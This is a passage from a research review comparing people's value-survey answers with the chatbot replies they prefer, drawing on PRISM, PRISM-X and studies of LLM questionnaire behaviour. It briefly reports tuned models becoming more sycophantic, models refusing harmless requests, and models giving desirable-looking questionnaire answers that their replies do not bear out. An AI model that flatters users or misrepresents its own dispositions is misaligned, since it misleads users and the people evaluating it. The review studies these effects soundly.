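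In a 1987 survey, some respondents talked about the ideas in a question before answering it, and roughly three quarters of them showed some sign of being torn between conflicting considerations. One teacher wanted more government spending because education was in crisis. A month later, the same teacher wanted cuts because government was too big, and didn't mention education.

On this account, the mother has no single opinion of obedience for an interviewer to discover. The word in the survey may have reminded her of her own upbringing, or of a rude child on a bus. Her son's lie raises other considerations, such as whether he is afraid of her. Her survey answer and her request both draw on the same mix of considerations, but her request reflects the ones that come to mind in the situation where she needs help.

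Zaller and Feldman studied questions about government policy, and people may have firmer views on religion or raising children. Park and colleagues' participants gave the same answer to 79.5% of their General Social Survey questions when asked again only two weeks later.

Slovic (1995), in *The Construction of Preference*, argues that the method of asking partly creates the preference. In an experiment at a Las Vegas casino, people considered two bets. One gave them 11 chances in 12 of winning 12 chips and 1 in 12 of losing 24. The other gave them 2 chances in 12 of winning 79 chips and 10 in 12 of losing 5. Each is worth nine chips on average, and people chose the two about equally often. Yet 87% of those who chose the safer bet put a higher selling price on the riskier one. Slovic explains that a price is an amount of money, so naming one makes people give more weight to the amounts at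 stake, while choosing makes them give more weight to the odds.

Rating the importance of obedience and choosing between two replies are also different ways of expressing a preference, so the mother's rating and choice could conflict even if she made both carefully. But Slovic's argument weakens both survey answers and chosen replies as evidence of what people prefer, because he does not treat the choice as the true preference and the price as the mistake.

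### Limited insight into one's own choices

Nisbett and Wilson (1977), in *Telling More Than We Can Know*, asked 52 passers-by which of four pairs of nylon stockings was the best quality. The pairs were identical. People chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the one on the far left, yet nobody gave position as a reason, and nearly everyone denied that it could have mattered. Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people explain their choices with plausible theories rather than by observing the causes directly. Such explanations are accurate when the real cause is easy to notice and plausible.

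This argument applies mainly to profiles that describe how someone wants an assistant to behave, such as "prefers short, factual answers". Someone who says this is predicting what will please them, and they may be wrong. The argument mostly doesn't apply to a question about belief in God, which does not ask what caused a choice. Critics also faulted Nisbett and Wilson for not defining the mental processes they meant. The stocking study is also a problem for anyone who trusts choices more than statements, because a model trained on those 52 choices would learn to prefer whatever is on the right.

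### One attitude and many situations

Even a firm, accurately recorded attitude may not predict a single act well. In *Attitude-Behavior Relations*, Ajzen and Fishbein (1977) reviewed the research and described attitudes and actions by four elements: the target, the action, the context and the time. They found strong relations between attitudes and actions only when at least the target and the action matched closely. Neither matches well here, because the survey question is about what children in general should learn, while the mother is asking what to say to one boy after a lie.

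Weigel and Newman (1976), in *Increasing Attitude-Behavior Correspondence by Broadening the Scope of the Behavioral Measure*, measured the environmental attitudes of 44 residents of one town, then offered them various chances to act on those attitudes over the next eight months. The attitude score had an average correlation of 0.29 with any single act, but 0.62 with an index that combined the acts. A standard formula explains the difference. If each of k acts has a correlation of r with the attitude, and the acts have an average correlation of ρ with one another, the correlation between the attitude and their sum is

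R = r √( k / (1 + (k − 1)ρ) )

With ten acts, for example, an r of 0.29 and a ρ of 0.13 give an R of 0.62. Each act depends partly on circumstances, such as the weather or a busy week, and their effects tend to cancel out when the acts are added together.

The mother's survey answers may therefore predict the kind of advice she would generally like over a year better than they predict what she wants tonight. That is partly reassuring for a developer who cares about averages, but the mother reads one reply at a time, and each preference pair likewise records a single choice.

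### How people use rating scales

Many values questions ask for a rating, and people in some countries choose the ends of the scale more often than people in others. Most people also rate most values as important, and some give the answer they think is respectable, although researchers now attribute part of what was considered social desirability bias to other causes.

Suppose one respondent rates obedience 9 out of 10 and gives every other value about 9 as well. Another rates it 7 but gives most values about 5. Obedience stands out only for the second respondent, but a language model that turns each number into a sentence would describe the first as valuing it more. A developer can avoid this by subtracting each person's average before writing the profile, but this also removes any real difference in how strongly people hold their values overall. The mother's list doesn't have this problem,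 because she either ticked a quality or didn't.

### Which replies the obedience answer rules out

Suppose that the mother's tick is accurate and that she still thinks obedience is especially important. An assistant could give her many replies about her son, including these:

| Reply | How it fits the tick |
|---|---|
| Let it go, because teenagers don't owe their parents obedience | Almost ruled out |
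| Admit that the curfew is too strict and agree on a new one with him | Less likely, but open |
| Take away his phone for two weeks and explain which rule he broke | Open |
| Ask him calmly why he lied before deciding on a punishment | Open |
| Reassure her that many teenagers lie, then help her write him a message | Open |

The tick is little help in choosing among the last three. One parent who values obedience may think punishment produces it, while another may think children obey parents they trust. These are descriptive beliefs, which PLURAL leaves out. The tick also doesn't show whether she wants a plan, a few sentences to say or sympathy.

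A language model that writes a preference pair from a survey answer, as in PLURAL, has to choose which reply the person would prefer. If the person ticked obedience, the easiest choice is to make punishment the preferred reply and a calm talk the rejected one. Training on many such pairs would teach a model that people who value obedience want to punish, even though no one told the interviewer that.

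How often this guess would be wrong depends on how closely the two are related. Suppose half of parents tick obedience, and 60% of them prefer the punishment, compared with 40% of the other parents. The correlation is then 0.2. Knowing whether a parent ticked obedience raises the chance of guessing their choice correctly from 50% to 60%, but a model that recommends punishment to every parent who ticked it would still be wrong for 40% of them.

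Her other answers could narrow this down. Schwartz, in *Value Priorities and Behavior*, treats a person's values as an integrated system, whereas earlier research studied a few selected values separately. If the mother also ticked tolerance and independence, the calm talk becomes more likely. A profile that keeps only the most striking answers would lose this information.

### What survey answers have in their favour

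National surveys use random samples, which include people who have never used a chatbot and would never volunteer to rate its replies. Ratings usually come from people who signed up to give them. For instance, *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) analysed data from crowdworkers. A 70-year-old farmer's values may be harder to infer from a survey than from a conversation, but the survey is far more likely to include him.

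A shared questionnaire also makes it easier to compare countries. When people write their own requests, the replies preferred in Brazil and Japan may differ only because Brazilians and Japanese asked about different things. Translation and response styles reduce this advantage but don't remove it.

The values people report in questionnaires correlate with what they do. Bardi and Schwartz (2003), in *Values and Behavior*, compared people's values with common, recurrent behaviours that express them. The relation was strong for tradition and stimulation (the desire for novelty and excitement), moderate for hedonism, power, universalism and self-direction, and only marginal for security, conformity, achievement and benevolence.

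Obedience belongs under conformity in this scheme, so the example of the mother involves one of the values less closely related to behaviour. A profile that describes a devout respondent's attachment to tradition has better support. But Bardi and Schwartz studied recurrent behaviour, where the effects of circumstances tend to average out, so the relation with any single choice is probably weaker. Lee, Bardi and colleagues, in *Are value–behavior relations stronger than previously thought?*, propose that a value is more closely related to behaviour among people who consider it very important. If so, a profile should be most reliable on the values that a respondent rates far above the rest.

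Choosing between replies has many of the same faults as answering a survey. A person who picks one of four replies is answering a closed-ended question with options written by a language model. The options may not include one that fits the person's values, as Zhang and colleagues found with independently written replies. Research reviewed by Chen and colleagues also found that people tend to rate replies higher when the replies agree with them, that models built to imitate those ratings favour long replies, and that some people's judgements change from one occasion to the next.

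The objection shows that a person's stated attitude and their preference in a particular conversation are different measurements, each with its own errors, and that neither can replace the other without a test. It doesn't establish that a developer should replace survey answers with records of chosen replies.

### Predicting a preference and deciding whether to serve it

Researchers can test whether people's survey answers predict which replies they prefer in conversation by collecting both from the same people. But a poor match would not show which measurement was at fault. Kalton and Schuman (1982), in *Effect of the Question on Survey Responses*, point out that a factual question has a true value that researchers could, at least in theory, determine. Opinion questions and preferences between replies have no such value.

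When a person's choice between replies conflicts with their general values, which one a model should serve is a separate, normative question. Suppose the mother compares two replies and picks the one that assures her she did nothing wrong, but a month later says she wishes the assistant had been firmer with her. Her choice concerns her actual problem, which is a reason to follow it, but she may endorse her general values on reflection, when she is less upset. Predicting her choices more accurately would not settle which should count.

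Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman (2024), in *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?*, argue that models should be aligned to something more specific than a survey answer and more considered than a choice. They describe a value as the things a person pays attention to when making a meaningful choice in a particular kind of situation. A chatbot interviews people about a situation, such as how an assistant should advise someone considering an abortion, and helps them put into words what they attend to. Other participants then judge whether a person who moved from one value to another in that situation would have become wiser. These judgements link the values into a network, which a model could use to find the wisest value for a request.

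In an interview like this, the mother might say that she looks for moments when her son can admit a mistake without fear. That would favour the calm talk and is consistent with her having ticked obedience. Klingefjord and colleagues tried the method with a representative sample of 500 Americans on three divisive requests, and 89.1% felt well represented by the process. That figure measures how people felt about the procedure, not whether they would prefer the replies of a model trained on the result. A language model also helped word the values and may have biased them. The network is not a way to achieve pluralistic steerability, because it points to the wisest value for a situation regardless of who is asking. An assistant could adapt the interview for that purpose by asking the mother a question or two before advising her.

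In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) reject preferences as the target of alignment. They argue that preferences leave out much of what people mean by their values, because a ranking of options doesn't include the reasons for it. People may also hold values that they can't trade off on a single scale, and no ranking represents these properly. They propose that an AI system should follow normative standards suited to its social role, and that the people it affects should negotiate those standards.

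Such standards might require an assistant that advises parents to be honest with the mother and to consider her son's welfare, even if she would prefer to hear that she is right. Neither her survey answer nor her choice between replies records her son's interest in the reply. The assistant could still adapt its advice to her values within these limits, so it would need some evidence of what they are.

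The affected people would have to agree on a standard, but parents disagree about how much obedience to expect. If developers and their most active users negotiated the standard, it might reproduce the secular, self-expressive outlook that Zhang and colleagues found in models' default replies. The negotiators could learn from national surveys what other people believe, even if those surveys are a poor guide to what any one person wants from a conversation.

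## How people's stated priorities compare with the replies they reward

In late 2023, Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues recruited 1,500 paid online participants, born in 75 countries, for *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (2024). The participants first filled in a survey about what they wanted from an AI system, then rated models' replies to their own requests.

### What PRISM participants did

The survey asked people to set a slider between "Strongly disagree" and "Strongly agree" for statements such as "It is important that an AI language model produces factual and informative responses". Other statements covered topics such as creativity, safety, helpfulness and whether replies reflect the person's own values. Participants also described in their own words how an AI should behave, and wrote a few sentences about their values and guiding principles.

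They then held up to six conversations, two about anything they liked, two about something important to them, and two about something controversial in their community or country. Up to four models, drawn from a pool of 21, answered each opening request, and the participant rated every reply on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect", which recorded a score from 1 to 100. After each conversation, they rated how well the best reply did on seven of the survey's attributes and how much each attribute influenced their choice.

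Participants broadly agreed that factuality, fluency and helpfulness were priorities, with average ratings between 86 and 89 out of 100. They disagreed more about whether replies should reflect their own values, which averaged 54 with a standard deviation of 26.

Kirk and colleagues found that these stated priorities correlated only weakly with the reasons people later gave for their choices. They suggest that people may find it hard to say in general terms what they want, or that none of the replies may have been good on the attribute they cared about. The attribute may also have been irrelevant to the conversation, as when someone who cares a great deal about safety asks for a recipe. Or people may have found something else about the replies more interesting during a short paid task. Only the first explanation would mean that the survey answer describes the person poorly.

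The ratings contained real disagreement that a good profile might explain. Kirk and colleagues found that seven religious and seven non-religious participants had sent near-identical requests asking whether God exists, and reported that people's preferences differed even when they had asked the same thing. In the representative American sample, the most popular model had at most a 45% chance of being someone's favourite among the four they saw.

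### Three ways to measure whether a reply is factual

Chen and colleagues used PRISM to test whether people who prioritise an attribute reward it more. They analysed 29,347 replies rated by 1,396 participants and compared only replies to the same request, which removes differences between topics and between generous and strict raters. In simplified form, their model of a rating is

rating = baseline for the conversation + Σ (wₖ + γₖ Sₖ) xₖ

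where xₖ is how much of attribute k the reply has compared with the other replies, wₖ is how much people reward that attribute on average, and Sₖ is how highly this person ranks it relative to their other priorities. The important quantity is γₖ. If it is positive, people who prioritise the attribute also reward it more.

Computing xₖ requires scoring replies on attributes such as factuality and safety, which Chen and colleagues did in three ways. The first uses a text measure designed for each attribute. For factuality, they counted numbers and capitalised words, except those that begin a sentence. For safety, they counted phrases that urge caution, and for helpfulness they measured how similar the reply's wording was to the request.

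The second way combines 12 text measures, including length and formatting, and weights each by how well it predicted participants' own judgements of the attribute. The third uses the reputation of the model that wrote the reply, meaning how well other participants thought that model performed on the attribute, and does not use the reply's text. Chen and colleagues calculated the weights and reputations from one half of the participants and applied them to the other half.

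| Measure of the attribute | Average γ, each measure alone | Average γ, all three together |
|---|---|---|
| Designed text measure | 0.08 | 0.00 |
| Weighted combination of text measures | 0.42 | 0.33 |
| Reputation of the model | 0.93 | 0.85 |

The link between stated priorities and ratings was indistinguishable from zero with the designed text measures, but clearly positive with the models' reputations. Even then, it was small compared with the typical gap between a participant's highest-rated and lowest-rated replies to one request, which was 52 points on the 100-point rating scale.

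The text measures failed partly because they did not capture what people perceived. Replies with more cautious phrases did not seem safer to participants, and replies with more numbers and names hardly seemed more factual. Longer replies did seem more factual, but the survey had not asked about length. The zero in the first row is therefore weak evidence that people don't know what they want, and may only mean that counting capitalised words is a bad test of factuality.

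Models that seem factual also tend to seem helpful and fluent, so the reputation result could simply reflect people rewarding good models. Chen and colleagues checked this. When they paired each priority with the reputation for a different attribute, the average γ fell from 0.93 to −0.06. When they removed general quality from the reputations, it was still 0.29. People who care about creativity therefore seem to favour models that others find creative. Chen and colleagues added this comparison after writing their analysis plan, so it is exploratory.

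The most relevant attribute for this question is whether a reply reflects the person's values, and the link disappeared for that attribute. With all three measures in the statistical model, γ for values was 0.10, 0.19 and 0.17, none distinguishable from zero. A reputation can't work well for values because, although most people mean roughly the same thing by a fluent reply, a reply that reflects one participant's values may offend another. Averaging participants' judgements of a language model therefore reveals little about whose values it reflects.

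A model's reputation could help a developer choose which of several models should serve a person. But training on preference pairs requires choosing between two particular replies, and the stated priorities were of little use for that.

### What people asked for in their own words

Length had the strongest association with ratings. A one-standard-deviation increase in a reply's length went with a rating 5.6 points higher, compared with 3.7 points for relevance to the request. Refusals and phrases such as "as an AI" went with a rating 2.1 points lower.

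After each conversation, participants could write what they would change. Chen and colleagues used a set of rules to identify requests about length, and found that 7% of participants asked for shorter replies and 24% for longer or more detailed ones. These requests did match people's ratings. Participants who asked for shorter replies more often in their other conversations gave length less weight, by about 0.8 points per standard deviation in how often they asked. The result was similar (0.7 points) when only earlier conversations counted, so the requests could predict later ratings. Participants' relative priorities from the survey added no detectable information about the weight they put on length beyond what the requests provided.

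This favours specific requests over general priorities, but the comparison isn't quite fair because the survey had no question about length. A direct question about it might have worked as well as the requests did. The rules for flagging requests were also crude. An independent coder checked a sample and found that about three quarters of the flagged requests were genuine, but that the rules missed roughly four in five genuine requests.

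### Predicting the next choice

Chen and colleagues also measured how much each kind of personal information helps predict which of two replies a person will rate higher. They began with a pooled model, which uses the features of the replies and what people in general reward, but nothing about the individual. It ordered 65.8% of held-out pairs correctly. They then added one kind of information at a time.

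| Information added | Change in accuracy (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Requests the person wrote in other conversations | +0.13 |
| The person's past ratings of particular models | +0.13 |
| The person's written wishes for an AI | +0.06 |
| Survey priorities, matched to models' reputations | +0.02 |
| The person's written description of their values | −0.03 |
| Survey priorities, matched to text measures | −0.23 |
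| Demographic details and experience with AI | −0.55 |
| No personal information, but a better pooled model | +1.11 |

In 1,000 pairs, the best personal information would correct about one mistake, and the better pooled model would correct about 11. Only the first of the personal gains was distinguishable from zero, and only barely. Most of the losses probably come from overfitting, where a model learns chance patterns in its training data that don't hold for new people.

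The written description of values is the nearest thing in PRISM to a values profile, and it didn't help. But Chen and colleagues only measured how similar its wording was to each reply. Someone who writes that honesty and family matter most might prefer a blunt reply that uses neither word. A language model that reasons about the description could do better, but they did not try that.

People's tastes differ even though the gains are small. Chen and colleagues estimated that the weight people give to length averages 0.23, with a standard deviation of 0.17 across people (both expressed here in standard deviations of a person's ratings). Someone one standard deviation below the average therefore hardly rewards length, while someone one standard deviation above it gives length about 1.7 times the average weight.

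People's tastes differ, but PRISM has too few conversations per person, a median of six, to recover those differences. When Chen and colleagues estimated each person's weights separately from two halves of their conversations, the two sets of estimates had an average correlation of only 0.02. They then simulated participants whose tastes differed by the estimated amount, and the correlation for length was still only 0.044.

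A standard formula gives an idea of how much more data it would take. If estimates from one batch of conversations have a reliability of r, estimates from a history n times as long have a reliability of

R = n r / (1 + (n − 1) r)

For the feature on which people differ most, r = 0.044 for about three conversations, so R reaches 0.5 when n is about 22. Half the variation in the estimates would then reflect real differences between people. This takes roughly 65 conversations per person, which many people now have with an assistant in a few months, so the limit applies more to PRISM than to a company with a long record of each user. A survey could be most useful for new users, who have no such record.

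### Models adapted to the same people two years later

The PRISM analysis concerns replies from models that knew nothing about the participants. In September 2025, Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *PRISM-X*, invited participants back to try models that had been adapted to them. The 530 people who took part came from 52 countries, and each talked to four models side by side without knowing which was which:

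- a generic model, Llama 3.1 8B Instruct
- the same model after DPO on all PRISM participants' ratings pooled together
- the same model after DPO with an individual component for each person
- a prompted model, which received a written profile of the person and no further training

The individual component was ten vectors, learned from the person's own ratings, that the model received before the request as if they were ten extra words. No one can read these vectors as a description of the person.

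Each participant had four rounds of conversation, on topics that included their emotional wellbeing and anything they liked. They first chose the best of four opening replies, then talked to all four models, ranked and rated them, and stated how much they would pay for a weekly subscription.

| Model | First choice after the opening replies (%) | Rating compared with generic model | Weekly payment compared with generic model |
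|---|---|---|---|
| Individually tuned | 31.8 | +5.8 | +$0.43 |
| Tuned on pooled ratings | 28.5 | +4.3 | +$0.33 |
| Generic | 22.0 | – | – |
| Prompted with a profile | 17.7 | −3.6 | −$0.22 |

If people had chosen at random, each model would have been the first choice 25% of the time. Both tuned models clearly beat the generic one. About three quarters of the improvement in average rating (4.3 of 5.8 points on a 100-point scale) came from pooled tuning, which was the same for every user. The individual component added the other 1.5 points, and its advantage over pooled tuning in the final rankings was not statistically significant.

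Part of that pooled gain could still come from people's own earlier data. Kirk and colleagues note that people may have returned to topics they raised in 2023, in which case the pooled model had already learned from similar requests, including their own.

The prompted model's poor result is more relevant to written profiles. Some participants' profiles listed only demographic details such as age, gender and employment, while the rest also included a GPT-4o summary of the person's stated wishes for an AI and their earlier conversations and ratings. Kirk and colleagues describe the differences between their versions of the prompted model as minimal and mostly report the versions' results together.

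Their average ratings suggest a larger difference. The model with demographic profiles averaged 52 and the one with summaries averaged 59. The individually tuned model averaged 65, which puts the generic model at about 59 (65 − 5.8). On these figures, summaries did no better than no profile, and demographic profiles did seven points worse. Different people judged the two kinds of profile, so some of the gap may come from differences between the raters.

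Kirk and colleagues caution that they used small open models (8 and 70 billion parameters) and unoptimised prompts, so a stronger model might make better use of the same profiles. None of the profiles contained answers to a value survey.

### Longer, more flattering replies

People rewarded the tuned models partly for writing longer replies. The tuned models' opening replies averaged 355 characters, compared with 306 for the generic model and 262 for the prompted model. Each additional 100 characters raised the odds that a participant chose a reply by 57%.

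Reply length is enough to account for much of the result. The tuned models' replies were 49 characters longer than the generic model's, which would multiply their odds of winning by 1.57^0.49, or about 1.25. The actual factors were 1.31 for pooled tuning and 1.46 for individual tuning. The prompted model's replies were 44 characters shorter, which predicts a factor of 0.82, and the actual factor was 0.80. The prompted model may have lost simply because its profile made it write less.

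When Kirk and colleagues adjusted for reply length, the individually tuned model kept a significant advantage over the generic one, while the pooled model's advantage shrank more. This adjustment may overcorrect, though, because the replies were only about 50 words long and an extra clause could have contained something the person needed.

Kirk and colleagues had GPT-5.4 score every conversation from 1 to 10 on several traits. The tuned models scored 0.50 higher than the untuned ones on sycophancy, which covers flattery and excessive agreement, 0.63 higher on seeking a relationship with the user, and 0.46 higher on giving specific advice rather than generalities. All three traits correlated with higher ratings, even after adjusting for length.

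Multiplying each increase by the rating points that went with it gives a rough estimate of how much it mattered. Specificity accounts for about 2.2 points (0.46 × 4.88), sycophancy for 1.1 and relationship-seeking for 0.7, out of a gap of about seven points between the tuned and untuned models. Flattery therefore explains some of the tuned models' advantage, but not most of it.

In the 2023 PRISM survey, some participants who added their own wishes asked for an AI that would challenge their biases, but a model trained on ratings learned to agree with people more. This difference complicates any plan to replace surveys with ratings. Kirk and colleagues also warn that the traits people reward in a short test may not serve them well over months or years of use, which they did not measure.

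People's stated wishes, meanwhile, looked stable. When they reread the description of an ideal AI they had written two years earlier, 92% agreed that it still reflected their preferences. But it's easy to agree with one's own earlier words, and 47% made changes when they could edit the description. Over those two years, the share who used a language model every day rose from 5% to 32%.

Participants also found methods that use their stated preferences or ratings more acceptable than methods that infer what they want from sources such as demographic details, chat history or psychological traits. The average scores were 74 and 53 on a 100-point scale.

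### Whether a model can pick a person's favourite from a profile

PLURAL depends on a language model's ability to infer which reply a respondent would prefer, and PRISM-X included a test of that ability. Kirk and colleagues gave GPT-4o each participant's demographic details, written wishes for an AI, description of their own values and four conversations, then asked it to rank the models as that person would.

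GPT-4o picked the person's favourite 40.1% of the time, compared with 25% for random guessing. The best possible score is well below 100%, because people's own ratings and rankings from the same round agreed on the favourite only 68.8% of the time. GPT-4o therefore beat guessing by 15.1 points, about a third of the 43.8-point gap between guessing and people's own consistency.

Kirk and colleagues did not run GPT-4o without the profile. Some of its success must come from general tastes, since it favoured longer and more specific replies much as people did. Unlike people, it was also strongly biased towards the first conversation it read, ranking it best 33.8% of the time and the last one 15.0%. A newer model would probably do better, but PLURAL's evaluation included no check of this kind.

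### Readers' stated tastes and their choices

Creative writing is a useful second case because tastes differ so much. For *LiteraryTaste*, Chung, Padmakumar and colleagues (2025) asked 60 people about their reading habits, favourite genres and what they look for in a text. Each person then chose between 100 pairs of short passages. When three readers judged the same pairs, they agreed only slightly more than chance would predict (kappa = 0.14).

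Chung and colleagues tried to predict each reader's choices from their survey answers or from their other choices.

| Method | Information about the reader | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned text model | 90 of their choices | 75.7 |
| Simple statistical model | 90 of their choices | 62.4 |
| o4-mini, an OpenAI model | Profile written from 90 of their choices | 61.4 |
| o4-mini | Survey answers and demographic details | 61.4 |
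| Simple model with weights predicted from the survey | Survey answers and demographic details, new readers | 63.4 |

Chung and colleagues conclude that stated preferences were of limited use, mainly because the first row's score is so far above the others, but that score is probably too high. They tested the fine-tuned model on ten pairs at a time, after each of ten passes through the training data, and kept the best score. A model guessing at random would average about 74% if it made ten independent attempts at ten pairs and only the best one counted. Successive passes are far from independent, so the real inflation is smaller, but keeping the best score still favours the first row.

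The other rows give a fairer comparison, and in those the survey answers did as well as 90 choices. Both may have worked mostly because readers share tastes. Chung and colleagues don't report how well a model would predict an individual's choices without information about that person. When they asked o4-mini which passage people in general would prefer, it predicted the majority choice about as well as their best trained model, which reached 67.7%.

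LiteraryTaste is therefore weaker evidence than its headline suggests that people's choices reveal far more than a questionnaire. It also doesn't show that the questionnaire, which asks about reading in general and even how often people play sport, reveals much. Knowing how many books someone reads per month, for example, can hardly help a model choose between two passages.

### Personas built from past choices

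If people's choices are informative but hard to interpret, a language model could turn them into a written profile. *SynthesizeMe! Inducing Persona-Guided Prompts for Personalized Reward Models in LLMs* (Ryan, Shaikh and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to do this without asking the person anything. A model looks at a user's past requests, each with two replies, guesses which reply the user preferred and explains why. The method discards explanations that led to a wrong guess, repeats the process with different sets of examples, and keeps the explanations that best predict the user's other choices. The model then writes a persona from those explanations, and the method selects a few of the user's past choices to accompany it.

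Ryan and colleagues tested the method on PRISM and on Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare anonymous models. They kept only pairs on which several AI judges disagreed, so accuracy is low throughout. For PRISM, Llama 3.3 with 70 billion parameters produced these results:

| What the model received | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| Nothing about the person | 54.4 |
| Demographic details | 53.9 |
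| Persona written from past choices | 53.8 |
| Persona and selected past choices | 57.0 |
| Selected past choices alone | 57.8 |

The persona alone did not help this model. It improved when shown actual choices, which keep details that a description loses. Results for smaller models were more favourable to personas, though all the gains were small. A 70-billion-parameter model fine-tuned on pooled ratings, with no information about the individual, reached 63.5%. Adding personas and training on them raised this to 64.0%, a difference within the margin of error.

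More data per person helped on Chatbot Arena, where accuracy rose by about 0.8 points with each additional choice from 2 to 15. Chen and colleagues found no clear rise with more conversations in PRISM. Ryan and colleagues suggest one possible reason is that PRISM users gave several of their ratings within the same conversation, so each new rating adds less.

Ryan and colleagues also checked whether the personas agreed with what people had said they wanted from an AI. GPT-4o-mini judged 56.1% of the personas from the largest model to be a strong match for the same person's written wishes, compared with roughly 46% to 47% of personas paired with someone else's wishes. Many people want much the same things, such as honest and accurate answers, so this test can't distinguish well between a poor persona and an accurate persona of someone with common wishes.

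### No value survey in any of these datasets

None of these studies links people's answers to a value survey with the same people's ratings of replies. PRISM's sliders record what people want from an AI system and don't cover obedience, religion or work. One slider records whether a person thinks an AI should reflect their values, but not what those values are, so a devout Catholic and a committed atheist could both set it to 90.

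The weak link between PRISM's priorities and people's ratings therefore can't be applied directly to survey-grounded profiles. Their link to ratings could be weaker because a question about obedience is less directly related to a chatbot's reply than a question about factuality, which leaves more room for error in inferring what someone wants. It could also be stronger because answers about religion or divorce differ sharply between people, whereas nearly everyone says they want factual replies, so that answer can't distinguish one person from another. Researchers have found that people's questionnaire profiles predict which replies they identify with, which suggests that these differences also matter when people read replies.

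An effect of values would also have been hard to detect in PRISM. Its models were told to keep replies to about 50 words, which leaves little room to take a position on abortion or immigration and explain it. If all four replies to a question about marriage were politely secular, as Zhang and colleagues' results make likely, a religious participant could only choose the longest or the friendliest. Her ratings would then reflect length and warmth, and her survey answers would seem useless for predicting them.

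## Whether value changes learned from surveys appear in a model's conversation

Researchers can give a model a value questionnaire and compare its answers with its replies to users, a comparison PRISM did not allow for people. If the two are closely related, a developer who changes the questionnaire answers can expect the model's advice to change too. Most experiments from 2025 and 2026 find only a loose connection, which is hard to reconcile with PLURAL's gains on open-ended dilemmas.

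### One model measured in two ways

In *Human Psychometric Questionnaires Mischaracterize LLM Behavior*, Song, Choi and colleagues (2025) gave eight open models from the Gemma, Qwen and GPT-OSS families the 40-item and 21-item versions of the Portrait Values Questionnaire, along with a long and a short personality questionnaire. The Portrait Values Questionnaire covers ten basic values from Schwartz's theory, such as tradition, security and benevolence.

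For replies, the team used *Value Portrait* (2025), a dataset of 104 real requests with five possible replies to each. The requests come from people's conversations with chatbots, from Reddit and from the advice column Dear Abby. To find out which values a reply expresses, *Value Portrait* had 681 people rate how similar the replies were to their own thinking. It linked a reply to tradition, for example, if the reply's ratings correlated at 0.30 or higher with the raters' tradition scores.

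The models did not write anything for this test. Song and colleagues calculated how probable each model found each of the 520 replies, and gave each value c a score:

score(c) = the average, over requests s, of the mean log P(r | s) for the replies r linked to c

Here P(r | s) is the probability that the model would answer request s with exactly the reply r. The team then ranked the ten values by score and compared this ranking with the one from the questionnaire. The table gives the average rank correlation across the eight models.

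| Measures compared | Values | Personality |
|---|---|---|
| Long and short questionnaire | 0.74 | 0.77 |
| Replies and long questionnaire | 0.31 | 0.26 |
| Replies and short questionnaire | 0.28 | 0.11 |

The models differed widely in how closely their replies matched the long value questionnaire. The correlation was 0.72 for the 72-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 and −0.08 for the 30-billion-parameter Qwen 3. In every model, hedonism ranked lower and power ranked higher in the replies than in the questionnaire. But most values ranked higher in the replies for some models and lower for others, so no single correction would make it possible to predict replies from questionnaire scores.

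The scoring favors short replies, whatever values they express, because the probability of a longer reply is a product over more words. Song and colleagues repeated the analysis with the probability averaged per word fragment, and the gap between the two kinds of agreement remained.

A bigger worry is that many of the links between replies and values may be due to chance. In the released data, 41 to 48 people rated each reply. With so few raters, a reply unrelated to a value would still reach a correlation of 0.30 a little over 2% of the time. The dataset pairs 520 replies with ten values, so chance alone could produce about 120 of its 286 links. Wrong links would lower the agreement between the replies and any questionnaire, so 0.31 probably understates how closely the models' answers and replies agree.

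### Questionnaire items with obvious subjects

When a model fills in a questionnaire, it tends to give similar scores to items about the same value, which some researchers take as a sign that models have stable values. In the long value questionnaire, the value behind an item explained 53% of the variation in scores, compared with 23% for randomly assigned labels. In conversational replies, the value explained no more of the variation than random labels would.

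Song and colleagues attribute the difference to wording. A personality item about having "a forgiving nature" comes close to naming the trait it measures, agreeableness. One of the dataset's requests asks whether to bring a girlfriend to a weekly cinema outing with a friend, which concerns the same trait without using any such word. They asked the models whether each item measured each value or trait, and scored the answers on a scale where 1 is perfect. The models scored 0.69 on the long value questionnaire and 0.09 on the requests and replies. A model that recognises what an item measures can give the answer it has learned to treat as desirable, and the questionnaire scores favoured kindness over power.

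To test this explanation, the team rewrote all 84 items of the two long questionnaires to hide their subjects. "Is talkative" became a description of someone who keeps a conversation going after others have run out of things to say. The share of variation that the trait explained fell from 49% to 24% in the personality questionnaire. In the value questionnaire it fell only from 53% to 43%, and not in every model, so the explanation is well supported for personality and less so for values.

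Assistant training seems to strengthen the effect. In four pairs of models from before and after such training, the share that the value explained rose from 42% to 61% on the original value items and stayed at 45% on the rewritten ones. World Values Survey questions name their subject just as openly, since a question about the importance of God mentions God. A model trained on them could therefore learn to answer such questions without learning anything it would use when a user describes a problem.

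Other teams have found similar gaps by other methods. Contreras (2026), in *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, wrote a questionnaire about things that only chatbots do, such as refusing harmless requests, in case questionnaires designed for humans had caused the gap. The models' answers still had an average correlation of only 0.09 with people's ratings of the models' open-ended replies. Verbosity was a partial exception, at 0.40.

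*Your LLM, Your Style* (2026) reports an average gap of 22.7 percentage points between models' questionnaire scores and their behaviour in concrete scenarios. *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs* (2026) derives its scenarios from the questionnaire statements themselves and still finds that the models' self-descriptions predicted their behaviour poorly.

### Personas that change answers more faithfully than replies

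Song and colleagues also told seven of the models to adopt one of eight demographic personas, such as an elderly or a right-wing person, and recorded how each of the ten values changed. They compared these changes with real differences between groups in the European Social Survey, using cosine similarity, which is 1 when the two sets point in the same direction, 0 when they are unrelated and −1 when they are opposite.

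| Persona | Long questionnaire | Short questionnaire | Replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Male | 0.68 | 0.42 | −0.59 |
| Female | 0.06 | 0.13 | 0.62 |
| Aged 20–39 | 0.95 | 0.60 | −0.26 |
| Aged 80 or over | 0.89 | 0.82 | 0.05 |
| Right-wing | 0.70 | 0.69 | −0.69 |
| Left-wing | 0.86 | 0.78 | 0.65 |
| No university degree | 0.53 | 0.71 | −0.40 |
| University degree | 0.10 | −0.42 | 0.35 |
| Average | 0.60 | 0.47 | −0.03 |

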